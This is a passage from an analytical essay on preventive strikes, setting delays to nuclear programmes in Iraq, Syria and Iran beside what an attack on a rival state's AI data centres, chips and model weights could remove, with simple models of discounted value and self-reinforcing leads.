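because a loss that arrives T years later counts for δᵀ as much. With δ at 0.95, a raid that gained five years was worthwhile only if Iraq was already more than 77 per cent likely to go for a bomb. For a ten-year delay the threshold falls to 60 per cent, and for a two-year delay it rises to 90 per cent. Braut-Hegghammer's evidence that no covert programme existed in 1981 suggests a lower q, though Saddam was at war with Iran by then and might well have ordered one later.

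The raid also left Iraq with some highly enriched reactor fuel. After invading Kuwait, Iraq began a crash effort to turn its reactor fuel into a weapon, but the 1991 war interrupted it. Inspectors then dismantled the wider programme under the ceasefire terms, including sites that the bombing had missed. Military defeat and the years of on-site inspection that followed therefore finally stopped Iraq.

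### Syria's reactor

The strike on Syria is the clearest success. On 6 September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a building at al-Kibar, in the country's eastern desert. American officials later identified it as a plutonium reactor built with North Korean help. Syria denied this and cleared away the ruins. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects nuclear programmes, concluded in 2011 that the building was very likely a reactor.

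No evidence has emerged that Syria tried to replace the reactor Israel bombed, so the delay stands at more than 19 years. The raid doesn't account for all of that delay, because a civil war broke out in 2011 and the armed group Islamic State later seized much of the region around the site. But Syria had also put its main effort into one building and relied on foreigners for the expertise. Few Syrians knew how to build such a reactor on their own, so Syria had little knowledge with which to start again after the attack. It had kept the project secret from the start, so it could give up without admitting anything. Israel made this easier by not acknowledging the attack until 2018.

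If the reactor had begun operating, Syria might have had enough plutonium for a first weapon within a few years, and then fought its civil war with that material on its territory. Even sceptics of preventive strikes can point to few drawbacks that offset the benefit of this one.

### The attack on Iran in June 2025

Iran had an entire nuclear industry at home, run mostly by its own engineers. It had declared 22 facilities to the IAEA under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Just before the attack, it had 9,875 kg of enriched uranium, including 440.9 kg enriched to 60 per cent, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections* notes that, by an IAEA yardstick, the 440.9 kg is enough for ten nuclear weapons if Iran enriches it further. Most of the work in enrichment comes early, so uranium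 at 60 per cent has already had about 99 per cent of the work it needs to reach weapons grade.

Israel attacked Iran from 13 to 24 June 2025. On 22 June the United States bombed the nuclear complex at Isfahan and the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow, the latter deep inside a mountain. The IAEA assesses that the attacks affected an unfinished reactor and seven declared facilities that had held nuclear material. Another 13 facilities were not affected. It is not known whether the attacks affected a new enrichment plant at Isfahan.

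The strikes severely damaged Iran's nuclear machinery. Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that they destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating. The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, estimated that the strikes had knocked out nearly 22,000 centrifuges and left "no identifiable route" to weapons-grade uranium at those plants, according to Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025). In *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?*, Rauf (2025) describes satellite images that also show damage to a centrifuge factory and the destruction of plants that convert uranium into gas for enrichment or into the metal needed for a bomb's core.

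The uranium probably survived. It is in cylinders about the size of scuba tanks, and Iran stored much of it in tunnels under Isfahan. Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) cites the Institute's estimate that 265 to 287 kg of the most enriched material remains buried there. The Institute thinks up to 80 kg more could be at Fordow, with the rest at Natanz. Nobody has confirmed these figures on site.

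### Killing scientists

Israel also targeted Iran's nuclear scientists and engineers. Its ambassador to France said in June 2025 that the attacks had killed at least 14 of them, and that losing them all at once would set Iran back by years. One of the dead, Fereydoon Abbasi, had survived a bombing in 2010 and later headed Iran's atomic energy organisation.

The ambassador's claim is plausible if the dead included most of the few people who knew how to design a weapon. But Iran has been training nuclear specialists for decades, and outsiders can't measure how much expertise it lost. Iran doesn't need weapon designers until it starts building a weapon, so the killings will delay a bomb only if Iran decides to build one before it has trained replacements.

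Earlier killings did not stop the programme from growing. Assassins killed four Iranian nuclear specialists between 2010 and 2012, and in November 2020 they killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, who had led the weapons project that Iran suspended in 2003. Iran blamed Israel. Within days of Fakhrizadeh's death, the Iranian parliament passed a law ordering more enrichment and less access for inspectors. Iran stopped applying several inspection arrangements in February 2021 and began enriching uranium to 60 per cent that April, after an explosion at Natanz. Iran might have taken these steps anyway, because the United States had abandoned the nuclear agreement in 2018 and the law was in preparation before the killing. Still, losing Fakhrizadeh did not keep Iran from enriching uranium to its highest level yet within five months.

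### Months or years

President Trump said the bombing had obliterated Iran's nuclear sites. Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, said it had achieved nothing significant, although his foreign minister admitted the damage was serious. More careful estimates also varied widely.

| Who gave the estimate | Length of the delay | What the estimate covered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US Defense Intelligence Agency, in an early assessment | A few months | The programme |
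| Rafael Grossi, head of the IAEA | Months | Getting some centrifuges running again |
| US Department of Defense | One to two years, probably closer to two | The programme |
| John Ratcliffe, director of the CIA | Years | Rebuilding the main facilities |
| Israel Atomic Energy Commission | Many years | Iran's ability to develop nuclear weapons |

Whether the attack was worthwhile depends heavily on where in this range the delay falls. By the earlier calculation, a ten-year delay is worth about sixteen times as much as a six-month delay.

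Part of the disagreement depends on what Iran would be rebuilding. Grossi and Ratcliffe could both be right, because Iran might get a few hundred centrifuges running at a small site within months and still need years to replace Natanz. Starting with uranium already enriched to 60 per cent, Iran would need only a few hundred machines to make enough weapons-grade material for a bomb. The loss of 22,000 centrifuges would set Iran back much further if it had to start again from natural uranium.

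The Israeli commission said the setback could last indefinitely if Iran did not regain access to nuclear material. That access seems to matter most. Iran has to rebuild an industry if it can't reach the cylinders, but if it can, it needs only a small hidden enrichment plant, a way to turn the product into metal and a team to design the weapon. It can work on all three at once, so the length of the delay depends on whichever takes longest. American officials emphasised the destroyed metal plant for this reason, and its loss may have mattered more than that of the thousands of centrifuges.

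The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* reports that Iranian officials later said the country had stopped enriching uranium because of the damage at Natanz and Fordow. If that is still true, enrichment has been stopped for about 18 months, far longer than the early estimate of a few months. But we can't tell how much of the delay is due to damaged equipment and how much to fear that any plant Iran reopened would be bombed, and the part due to fear will last only as long as the threat of more strikes.

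### A second war after eight months

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, two days after American and Iranian negotiators met in Geneva. The opening strikes killed Khamenei along with many senior officials, and his son Mojtaba succeeded him. Preventing an Iranian bomb was one of several stated aims, which at times included a change of government.

The second campaign seems to have added little to the nuclear damage. The IAEA used satellite images to identify damage to the entrance buildings of the underground plant at Natanz and severe damage to a heavy water plant. A structure about 350 metres from the reactor at Bushehr, Iran's only working nuclear power station, was also damaged. In June, after three months of war, the agency made no major changes to its assessment of the programme, according to The Algemeiner's *First IAEA Report on Iran’s Nuclear Program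 Since February Shows Little Change* (2026). The assessment stayed much the same partly because inspectors had seen almost nothing, so it is weak evidence that the programme had not changed.

The attackers went back to war after eight months, which casts doubt on the claim that the first attack had delayed Iran's nuclear programme by many years. It doesn't refute the claim, because they had other aims and might have feared a hidden stockpile more than a rebuilt factory. The second war was also far more expensive. The US Department of Defense put its military spending on the war at $48.3 billion by November 2026, and Iran responded to the attack by blocking trade through the Strait of Hormuz, which caused a worldwide fuel crisis.

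The two governments signed a memorandum to end the war in June 2026, but fighting resumed in early July. ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026) reports that, as of December, talks have stalled, the United States is enforcing a naval blockade, and the two sides are still exchanging strikes, though less intensely than in the first weeks. CBS News' *Live Updates* reports that President Trump has said it would "make sense" for Israel to resume its own strikes once it has a new government.

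### What inspectors can and cannot see

The IAEA had verified 432.9 of the 440.9 kg of Iran's most enriched uranium before June 2025, but has verified none of it since. Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation in July 2025. Iran agreed in September to restart inspections, then declared the agreement void in November after the agency's board passed a resolution critical of Iran. According to Murphy, the only inspections in the quarter before the board met in November 2026 were at Bushehr, which the war has left intact. Iran argues that it can't safely or legally carry out normal inspections under the threat of further attacks. The United States, Britain, France and Germany accuse it of stonewalling, and cite Grossi's repeated statements that nothing technical prevents his inspectors from returning.

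Some of this secrecy predates the bombing. In February 2021 inspectors lost access to the workshops that make centrifuge parts, so the IAEA did not know how many spare machines Iran had when the attack began. But the secrecy became much worse after the attack, as the new enrichment plant at Isfahan shows. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) recounts that Iran declared the plant on 12 June 2025 and the IAEA planned to inspect it the next day. Israel attacked on the morning of the planned inspection. Seventeen months later the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material. Iran says only that the plant was also attacked.

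Attention has since moved to Pickaxe Mountain, a deeply buried complex near Natanz. Ben-Yishai (2026) writes in *Why the US and Israel have not struck Iran’s Pickaxe Mountain* that Western intelligence has tracked centrifuges moving into it since autumn 2025. Sutherland and Cleary (2026) report in *What Is Pickaxe Mountain, Iran’s Underground Nuclear Site That Trump Is Threatening?* that Trump was less certain in July, saying, "They may have, we don't have it on record." He added that centrifuges meant nothing without uranium and that the United States was following the material. Ben-Yishai writes that an attack on the mountain would require proof of nuclear activity there, a fresh stock of the largest American bunker-busting bombs, and accuracy to within metres.

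American intelligence agencies reportedly think Iranians can still reach the uranium at Isfahan through a narrow opening. In February 2026 the IAEA noticed regular traffic at the tunnel entrance, which might have been preparation to move the cylinders or ordinary work to protect them. An observer who expects the worst will take either as evidence of a programme. The first attack removed most of the machinery, but it also removed most of the information that could have reassured the attackers that the attack had worked. This resembles the situation in Bas and Coe's model of a hidden programme, in which the attacker grows more worried the longer it goes without news.

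### Whether Iran now wants a bomb more

American intelligence agencies judged in March 2025 that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon and that Khamenei had not revived the weapons project suspended in 2003. Israel said Iran had secretly begun work on a weapon. If the American judgement was right, the attack in June delayed a capability that Iran had chosen not to use, and whether Iran decides to build a weapon in the future matters more than how many months it lost.

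It is hard to know how that decision has changed. Khamenei, who had issued a religious ruling against nuclear weapons, is dead. Al-Monitor's *Could Iran's nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?* (2026) suggests that Iran's case for building a weapon may be growing as the war continues. CBS News' *Iran War Updates* reports that Iranian officials vowed in November not to give up a "single particle" of enriched material, though that is also a sensible bargaining position for a state that never intends to make a bomb. The Osirak raid led to a covert programme that outsiders discovered only ten years later, so eighteen months of silence from Iran is no sign that it has given up on a bomb and is poor evidence that it has started building one.

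Iranian officials and some Western critics of the war agree that Iran's nuclear expertise largely survived. Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, said in December 2026 that Iranian technical skill would allow the country to rebuild its damaged sites, according to Press TV's *IAEA has no inspectors in Iran; Leader has not authorized talks* (2026). Press TV is a state broadcaster, and Eslami has reason to sound confident, but Ellie Geranmayeh of the European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, also told The New York Times that "the capability is largely still there". Both views are consistent with the assessment, which Ynet attributes to officials and nuclear experts, that the strikes slowed the programme significantly without eliminating it. Fuhrmann and Kreps were right that Iran would still have the people it needed to rebuild, but as far as outsiders can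 see, it has not done so in the "relatively short order" they expected.

Without the attacks, Iran would probably have remained close to a bomb and under partial inspection, with a growing stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. It might then have built a weapon within months of deciding to, or traded the stock away. Negotiators were due to meet again in June 2025 when Israel struck. Under an earlier deal, reached with six world powers in 2015, Iran shipped about 11 tonnes of enriched uranium abroad and let inspectors watch its centrifuge workshops, neither of which the bombing has achieved. Iran's engineers kept their knowledge under that deal too, and less than three years after the United States withdrew from it, Iran was enriching to 60 per cent.

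## What an attack on AI facilities could and could not remove

The machinery that makes and runs an AI model fills large buildings and can use as much electricity as a small city, and bombs can destroy it much as they destroyed Iran's enrichment plants. The model itself is harder to eliminate because its owner can copy it in an afternoon. Iran could not copy its enriched uranium, so the effect of the strikes depended heavily on what happened to a few hundred kilograms of it.

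### The parts of an AI programme

The table divides a programme into eight parts. The last column gives rough estimates of how long the rising state, R, would need to replace each part if an attack destroyed all of it at R's main sites and spared the other seven.

| Part | Typical size | How R can copy it or back it up | Time to replace |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model weights | One or two terabytes for a very large model | Exact copies on ordinary storage | Hours from a copy, months of retraining without one |
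| Training code and ideas | Small enough for a laptop | Backups, papers and people's memories | Hours to weeks |
| Training data | Tens of terabytes of text or more | Backups; much of it is also on the public web | Days from a backup, months without one |
| Researchers | Hundreds to a few thousand people | Only by training others | Years for the most expert |
| Chips | Dozens to run one large model, 100,000 or more for the largest training runs | Spare stock or rented chips | Months if R can buy them, years if it can't |
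| Data centres | Billions of dollars for a large site | Other sites | One to three years |
| Power supply | About 150 megawatts for 100,000 chips | The public grid and generators | Weeks for cables, years for large turbines and transformers |
| Chip factories | Often over ten billion dollars each | Hardly at all | Three to five years or more |

The first three parts are all files. Training data takes up more room than weights, but still a manageable amount. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in 2024, on 14.8 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At about four bytes each, they would take up some 60 terabytes, which fits on a handful of large hard drives. If R lost every copy, it could download much of the text again, but it would have to filter that text again and might never recover data from its own users.

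Researchers mostly work in city offices, often far from the data centres they use, so bombing the data centres would kill few of them. An attacker would have to target the researchers themselves, as Israel targeted nuclear scientists in Iran. They also outnumber the fifty or so top weapons designers that Dennis described. DeepSeek's report on V3 lists about 200 authors, and hundreds of people at other companies do similar work.

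Chip factories take the longest to replace, but attacking them could backfire. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, so a declining state, D, that bombed TSMC's factories would cut off its own supply. Factories belonging to the rising state, R, would make a better target. China, for example, has several, and export controls keep it from buying the most advanced chipmaking machines, so it would struggle to rebuild its factories.

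### Copying a large model

Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, is one of the largest models that anyone can download. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the page that accompanies the download, gives its size as 2.8 trillion parameters. Most parameters take up half a byte each, and if all of them did, the model would take up 1.4 terabytes. *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026) gives the download size as 1.56 terabytes, which is larger because Moonshot stores some of the numbers more precisely.

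A byte is eight bits, so the whole model is about 12.5 trillion bits. Copying it takes about 35 hours over a connection of 100 megabits a second, which many homes have. It takes three and a half hours at one gigabit a second and 21 minutes at ten. A courier could also carry it on a pocket-sized drive.

A few extra copies make the weights very hard to destroy. Suppose R stores ten copies in different places and an attacker has a 90 per cent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance that at least one survives is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. With twenty copies it is about 88 per cent. Even if the attack came during training, R would probably lose little completed work, because developers regularly save the partly trained model and can resume from the last saved version.

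R's one good reason not to make many copies is that each one gives a spy another chance to steal the model. A laboratory that keeps its best model in a single heavily guarded data centre is better protected against theft but could lose the model to one missile. R can reduce this risk by encrypting a backup and storing the key elsewhere.

### How quickly others catch up

If R did lose every copy of its weights, it could download the best open-weight model and work from that. It would lose roughly the gap between the two models. On an index of capability that the research organisation Epoch AI compiles from many tests, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. An October 2025 estimate put the lag at about three months.

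The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has measured somewhat longer lags. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this open-weight model, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older. In April, CAISI had estimated that another open-weight model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, was about eight months behind.

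Lags in hacking ability matter more to a rival's military strength. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, puts leading open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier in mid-2026, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.3 in October 2026. The two organisations used different tests, so the later figure doesn't necessarily mean the gap is widening again.

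These measurements may make open-weight models look better than they are, because developers can tune a model to public tests, deliberately or not. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on the public tests among the 17 it used, but eight to ten months on those with secret questions. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) also found that Kimi K3 was well below the latest leading models at developing software attacks. Open-weight models could be even further behind a laboratory's best unreleased model.

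Even so, most of these estimates are between four and ten months. A rival that had reached the frontier and then lost everything it could have backed up would be set back by less than a year in model quality, if it still had the people and compute to use the models it downloaded. It could count on at least the models already released, since their developers can't withdraw them.

R could also recover some ground by distilling another developer's model. If each of the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's accusation contained about 1,000 words, together they would take up roughly 100 gigabytes, a fifteenth of the size of Kimi K3. R would still have them after an attack if it had a backup. To collect more answers, R would need access to a working model. D might be able to deny it that access by closing its accounts, but the number of fraudulent accounts in Anthropic's case suggests that closing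 them would be difficult.

Distillation probably doesn't transfer everything. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 does badly on the hardest software attacks. This would make sense if the models it learned from refused to demonstrate such attacks, but the low scores alone can't establish that distillation is the cause.

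Theft is harder to measure because a successful thief has no reason to announce it. People with legitimate access have leaked some models' weights. In 2023 someone put Meta's LLaMA model on the open internet about a week after Meta began sharing it with approved researchers. In January 2024 an employee of a customer of the French company Mistral leaked a version of a Mistral model. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and supercomputers. Stolen designs like these would help R rebuild a data centre, but R would still need the chips.

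The compute needed to reach a given level of performance has also been falling. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that it had been halving about every eight months, or falling by roughly 65 per cent a year. More recent figures from Epoch AI are consistent with a fast decline. OpenAI trained GPT-4, released in March 2023, with an estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and it scores 126 on Epoch's index. DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December 2025, scores 146 and took 4.2 × 10²⁴ operations, a fifth as many. If the two models were equally good, that would be a fall of about 45 per cent a year. DeepSeek's model is much better, so the true fall must have been steeper. Some of the fall may come from distillation.

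### Running a model and training its successor

An AI programme is vulnerable to attack even though its weights are easy to copy, because weights are useless without compute, which is large, visible, expensive and slow to replace. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Amazon has committed $220 billion to capital spending in 2026, most of it for new infrastructure, and plans to spend $6 billion on one campus in Louisiana. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes data centres as sprawling complexes that depend on exposed cooling units, generators and turbines. An attacker might therefore disable thousands of chips by hitting only this equipment.

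On this view, an attack could set back an AI programme further than a nuclear programme. Iran already had a stock of highly enriched uranium, so any new centrifuges would have had little further enrichment to do. A state that wants a better AI model than any that exists has no such stockpile, and may need a large part of its compute for months.

How much this matters depends on whether R wants to run a model it already has or train a better one. Running one copy of Kimi K3 takes little equipment, because its weights fit in the memory of a single server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips, which hold 288 gigabytes each. Moonshot recommends 64 or more chips for serving many users at once, according to Thunder Compute, which rents out chips. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on ordinary cloud servers, using weights it downloaded from a public website.

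Training takes far more. The next table uses Epoch AI's compute estimates and assumes that a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about what an Nvidia H100 achieves in practice.

| Model | Operations used in training | Time on 100,000 chips | Time on 10,000 chips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 1.2 days | 12 days |
| GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 19 days | 6 months |
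| Grok 4 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 5 months | 4 years |

Epoch calls its figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 speculative. The table also leaves out experiments and failed runs, which can use more compute than the final run.

If an attack destroyed 90 per cent of R's 100,000 chips, R would keep nearly everything its existing models can do, at a smaller scale, but a successor that needed as much compute as Grok 4 would be greatly delayed. With the remaining 10,000 chips, R could still train a model like DeepSeek-V3.2 in under a fortnight, or run about 150 installations of Kimi K3 with 64 chips each. A training run on the scale of Grok 4 would take four years instead of five months.

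The smaller scale could itself be a serious loss. One copy of a model can help a hacker find a weakness in a network, but replacing a large part of a country's office work might take millions of copies running at once. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, lists as an open question how much a nation's growth and military advantage will depend on the compute it has for running models. If they depend on it heavily, destroying data centres would reduce R's present strength as well as its future strength.

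Pruet and colleagues also roughly estimate that the United States has more than five million AI chips. If an attack destroyed 90 per cent of those, the remaining 500,000 could complete a training run on the scale of Grok 4 in about a month. A rival with most of its chips at two or three sites would be much easier to cripple than one with an industry on the American scale.

### The strikes on data centres in the Gulf

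Iran tested some of this on 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel began their second war against it. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* reports that Iranian Shahed drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and that debris from a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. AWS rents computing power to other organisations. According to The Laconia Daily Sun, no country had deliberately attacked commercial data centres in wartime before.

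Iran's Revolutionary Guards published a list of 29 more targets, all technology sites in Bahrain, Qatar and the UAE, including some linked to Microsoft, Google and Nvidia, according to QOSHE's *Cheap Drones Complicate the Gulf’s AI Boom* (2026).

The drones damaged buildings and cut off power, and the water used to fight the fires did more damage. AWS groups its data centres into regions, each divided into availability zones with separate buildings and power so that one can fail without the others. This design worked at first. The Strategist's *Cloud to ground* reports that operators moved work to other zones and regions, and concludes that the systems that kept running were the most widely distributed, not the most heavily fortified.

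The damage proved more lasting than it first seemed. A second zone in Bahrain failed in April, which took the whole region offline. On 15 September AWS announced that it could not recover data stored only in Bahrain, or only in one of its three zones in the UAE (Markovic, 2026, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain*). The damage in Bahrain exceeded what AWS had designed its backup arrangements to withstand. AWS was still working on the other two zones in the UAE and promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027.

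Most customers resumed operations in other regions after some delay, either from backups or by copying data they could still reach. Those without a copy elsewhere lost their data permanently. A laboratory that kept its only copy of a model in an affected building would have lost the model too.

The buildings have been much slower to recover than the customers were. More than six months after a few cheap drones hit them, AWS had not restored normal service and gave no date for doing so. The continuing war explains part of the delay, since a company has little reason to install new equipment where more drones may arrive. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* reports that the UAE is considering putting data centres underground. That would protect the chips, but an attacker could still hit the equipment that carries their heat to the surface.

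The data centres Iran struck were general-purpose, and AWS could move the displaced work to its sites elsewhere in the world. Iran was trying to punish an American company and its hosts, and did not try to destroy every AWS site in the region or pursue the work to other continents. A state whose main sites were all attacked at once would have fewer places to move its work. *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans* (Soliman, May 2026) called it misguided to conclude that the strikes had ended the Gulf's ambitions in AI.

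### Spare sites, rented chips and falling needs

R could reduce the effect of an attack by dispersing its compute beforehand or renting more afterwards. Suppose R is about to use 150,000 chips for a training run as large as Grok 4's, which would take a little over three months. If an attack left R with 50,000 chips, including any it could rent abroad, the run would take nine and a half months, a delay of about six months.

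Foreign compute would be harder for D to attack because it belongs to someone else. Chinese companies have reportedly trained models on Nvidia chips in South-East Asian data centres, and D would have to strike a neutral country to destroy those chips. If D is the United States, it might not need to, because it could order American cloud companies to close R's accounts or threaten to stop selling chips to countries that let R use them. R would also have to compete with other customers for scarce capacity.

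Suppose instead that R keeps only 15,000 chips and can't get more. The same run would take about two years and eight months if R started it at once. But if the compute needed for a given performance falls by two-thirds each year, close to the 2024 estimate, R would finish sooner by waiting a year. The run would then take ten and a half months, ending about 23 months after the attack. That makes the delay about 19 months, rather than the 28 months from starting at once. If the compute needed only halves each year, the delay is about 25 months.

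The calculation treats the surviving chips as one machine, but chips that train a model together have to exchange data constantly, so 15,000 chips spread over thirty sites would train more slowly than 15,000 in one building. Dispersal would slow the running of a finished model much less, because each site can work on its own. Capable models may also come to run on smaller equipment. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics chips performed as well as the best models from no more than a year earlier.

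Hiding compute is a better defence for a state that mainly wants to use its existing models than for one trying to train a successor. A few hundred chips in an ordinary office building could run several copies of a very large model. Hiding 150,000 chips for training is much harder, because their power lines and cooling equipment would be easy to spot.

### A range for the erasable share

Suppose R's programme, starting from scratch, needs two years to build and equip a data centre and a third for experiments and a final training run as large as Grok 4's. An attack just before the final run destroys the main site, but the researchers and at least one copy of every important file survive. The erasable share is the resulting delay in months divided by 36.

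| R's situation after the attack | Delay | Erasable share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It only needs to run a model it already has | A few weeks | Below 0.05 |
| It can still use a third of the chips it planned to train on | 6 months | 0.2 |
| It keeps a tenth, but rebuilds the main site in a year | 10 months | 0.3 |
| It keeps a tenth and can neither rebuild nor rent | 19 months | 0.5 |

In the third row, R starts late but needs only a third of the compute it had planned to use, so its delay is shorter than the year it spends rebuilding. Experience in the Gulf suggests that rebuilding may take longer than a year while fighting continues.

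A reasonable range for training a successor is therefore 0.2 to 0.5, if the attack succeeds against R's main sites. The value would be close to zero if R had enough spare chips elsewhere to carry on as planned. It could exceed 0.5 if the attack also destroyed chip factories that R could not replace, or killed researchers who had not yet passed on their skills. With the stake and discount factor used earlier, a delay of six months is worth 0.13 of a year's prize to D, and a delay of 19 months is worth 0.40.

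The upper end of the range requires D to find nearly all of R's large sites and keep R from buying or renting replacements. The lower end is more likely if R has a large, scattered industry and friendly suppliers. D also has to know whether R's advantage will come from a successor model that R has not yet trained. If R already has a model that can do what D fears, and needs only a few thousand chips to use it, the first row applies no matter how many data centres D destroys.

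The range also assumes that D fears R reaching a fixed level of capability, such as the ability to break into well-defended networks. Efficiency gains reduce the compute needed to reach that level, which helps R get there even after an attack. But D may instead fear that R will overtake it, and the same gains also help D, which can apply them in data centres that are still intact. R might then recover the model it would have had after 19 months, but D could have moved further ahead in the meantime.

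## When a short delay can have a permanent effect

So far, we have valued a delay as if it gave the declining state, D, only extra years in its old position. But D might use those years to win the contest for good, and then it would not matter that the rising state, R, eventually recovers. The Allied attacks on the heavy water plant in Norway followed this logic, because they only had to delay a German bomb until Germany lost the war, which it did in May 1945. German scientists were still far from a bomb by then, so the attacks probably made little difference.

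### Winning during the delay

Suppose that in each year of the delay D has a chance h of securing an advantage that R can never reverse. A delay of T years then gives D a total chance of

1 − (1 − h)ᵀ

For a two-year delay, that is about 10 per cent if h is 0.05 and 64 per cent if h is 0.4.

If D succeeds, it avoids losing the stake, g, in every later year as well as during the delay. Adding this to the earlier formula gives the attack a value, before costs, of

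V = gδ[1 − (δ(1 − h))ᵀ]/(1 − δ)

The table uses the same stake (0.27) and discount factor (0.95) as before and gives values as multiples of one year's whole prize. A permanent halt would be worth 5.13.

| Length of delay | Nothing can be settled (h = 0) | h = 0.05 | h = 0.4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Six months | 0.13 | 0.26 | 1.26 |
| Two years | 0.50 | 0.95 | 3.46 |
| Five years | 1.16 | 2.06 | 4.82 |

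When h is 0.4, a six-month delay is worth slightly more than a five-year delay during which nothing can be settled. The most that D would give up for a two-year delay rises from 0.23 to 3.19. R also finds it harder to satisfy D with concessions, because R can still offer only the 0.27 it holds this year.

This is the strongest case for attacking a rival who will recover, but it holds only if D would not have the chance h without the delay. If D would be just as likely to win after R's rise, the extra years give D no advantage.

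An attack can also settle the contest against D. R might destroy D's laboratories in return, other countries might side with R, or a limited raid might grow into a war that D loses. Suppose that in the worst case D loses everything it would have kept in peace, which is 0.46 of the prize every year, starting next year, or 8.74 in total. Even if the attack did D no other harm, a two-year delay would justify it only if the chance of that loss were below 2.5 per cent with h at zero, 7 per cent with h at 0.05, or 26 per cent with h at 0.4.

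A high h also gives R a reason to attack. If D has a 40 per cent chance of winning for good in any given year, R can't safely wait to grow stronger.

### Whether a lead in AI reinforces itself

In a contest over AI, h can be high only if there is a point after which followers can no longer catch up. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, models when a temporary lead becomes a lasting one. The model tracks the gaps between a leading and a following economy in how good their AI is, how widely they use it, how much hardware they have to run it and, in some versions, how much other capital they have. The gaps are logarithms, so a gap of 0.1 means the leader is about 10 per cent ahead.

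Each gap shrinks or grows at its own rate. The gap in quality shrinks as the follower copies the leader, and at a rate of −0.14 a year it would halve in about five years. The rate is positive, and the gap grows, if better AI helps the leader improve its AI even faster, which people in the field call an intelligence explosion.

The gaps also affect each other. Businesses adopt good AI more widely, wide use produces experience that improves the AI, and the extra income pays for hardware that allows wider use. A lead can therefore grow even if the follower keeps copying. When hardware is plentiful, this happens if

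βρ > λ₁λ₂

where β is how strongly use improves quality, ρ is how strongly quality increases use, and λ₁ and λ₂ are the rates at which the gaps in quality and use would close by themselves. In one of Sytsma's illustrations, β and ρ are both 0.9 and both gaps close at 0.2 a year. The left side is 0.81 and the right side 0.04, so the lead grows. In another, AI progress hits a wall, β is 0.05, ρ is 0.1 and both gaps close at 0.25. The left side is then 0.005 and the right side 0.0625, and the lead disappears.

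A shortage of hardware slows this down, but it may not protect the follower, because the leader can spend its extra income on more hardware. The shortage then holds back the follower more than the leader.

Sytsma simulated 20 years of competition with thousands of randomly chosen settings. The economies were heading back towards parity in only 20 to 24 per cent of runs. The leader's income reached 100 times the follower's in 39 to 62 per cent. Giving the leader a head start of two years instead of three months made extreme gaps more common but hardly changed how often the lead faded.

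These percentages are not probabilities. Sytsma drew the rate for the quality gap evenly from between −0.30 and 0.50, so about five-eighths of the runs had an intelligence explosion built in. Those runs produced 96 per cent of the hundredfold gaps. The simulations help show what would follow from an intelligence explosion, but not whether one will happen.

The top of that range is a rough guess. AI software has recently been doubling in efficiency about every six months, a logarithmic growth rate of about 1.4 a year. Sytsma assumes that automating AI research would make this four times as fast, that half of the extra progress would improve the quality of AI in the economy, and that the leader would keep a quarter of the benefit to itself. The extra progress is three times the current rate, or 3 × 1.4, and multiplying that by a half and a quarter gives roughly 0.5. At that rate a gap doubles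 in 1.4 years. If AI made software progress only a fifth faster, the same calculation would give 0.035, and the gap would take about 20 years to double.

Sytsma's equations imply what a military attack would do, though Sytsma doesn't simulate one. The effects of an attack fade if leads fade by themselves, but if leads reinforce themselves, the effects depend on who is ahead afterwards. For example, we can consider the quality gap alone, growing at a rate of 0.5 a year, with R about 10 per cent ahead. Without an attack, R's AI would be 3.4 times as good as D's after five years. If an attack put R 10 per cent behind, D would have that advantage after five years instead, even though R had lost only a few months of progress. But if the attack only halved R's lead, it would delay R's dominance by 1.4 years and change nothing else.

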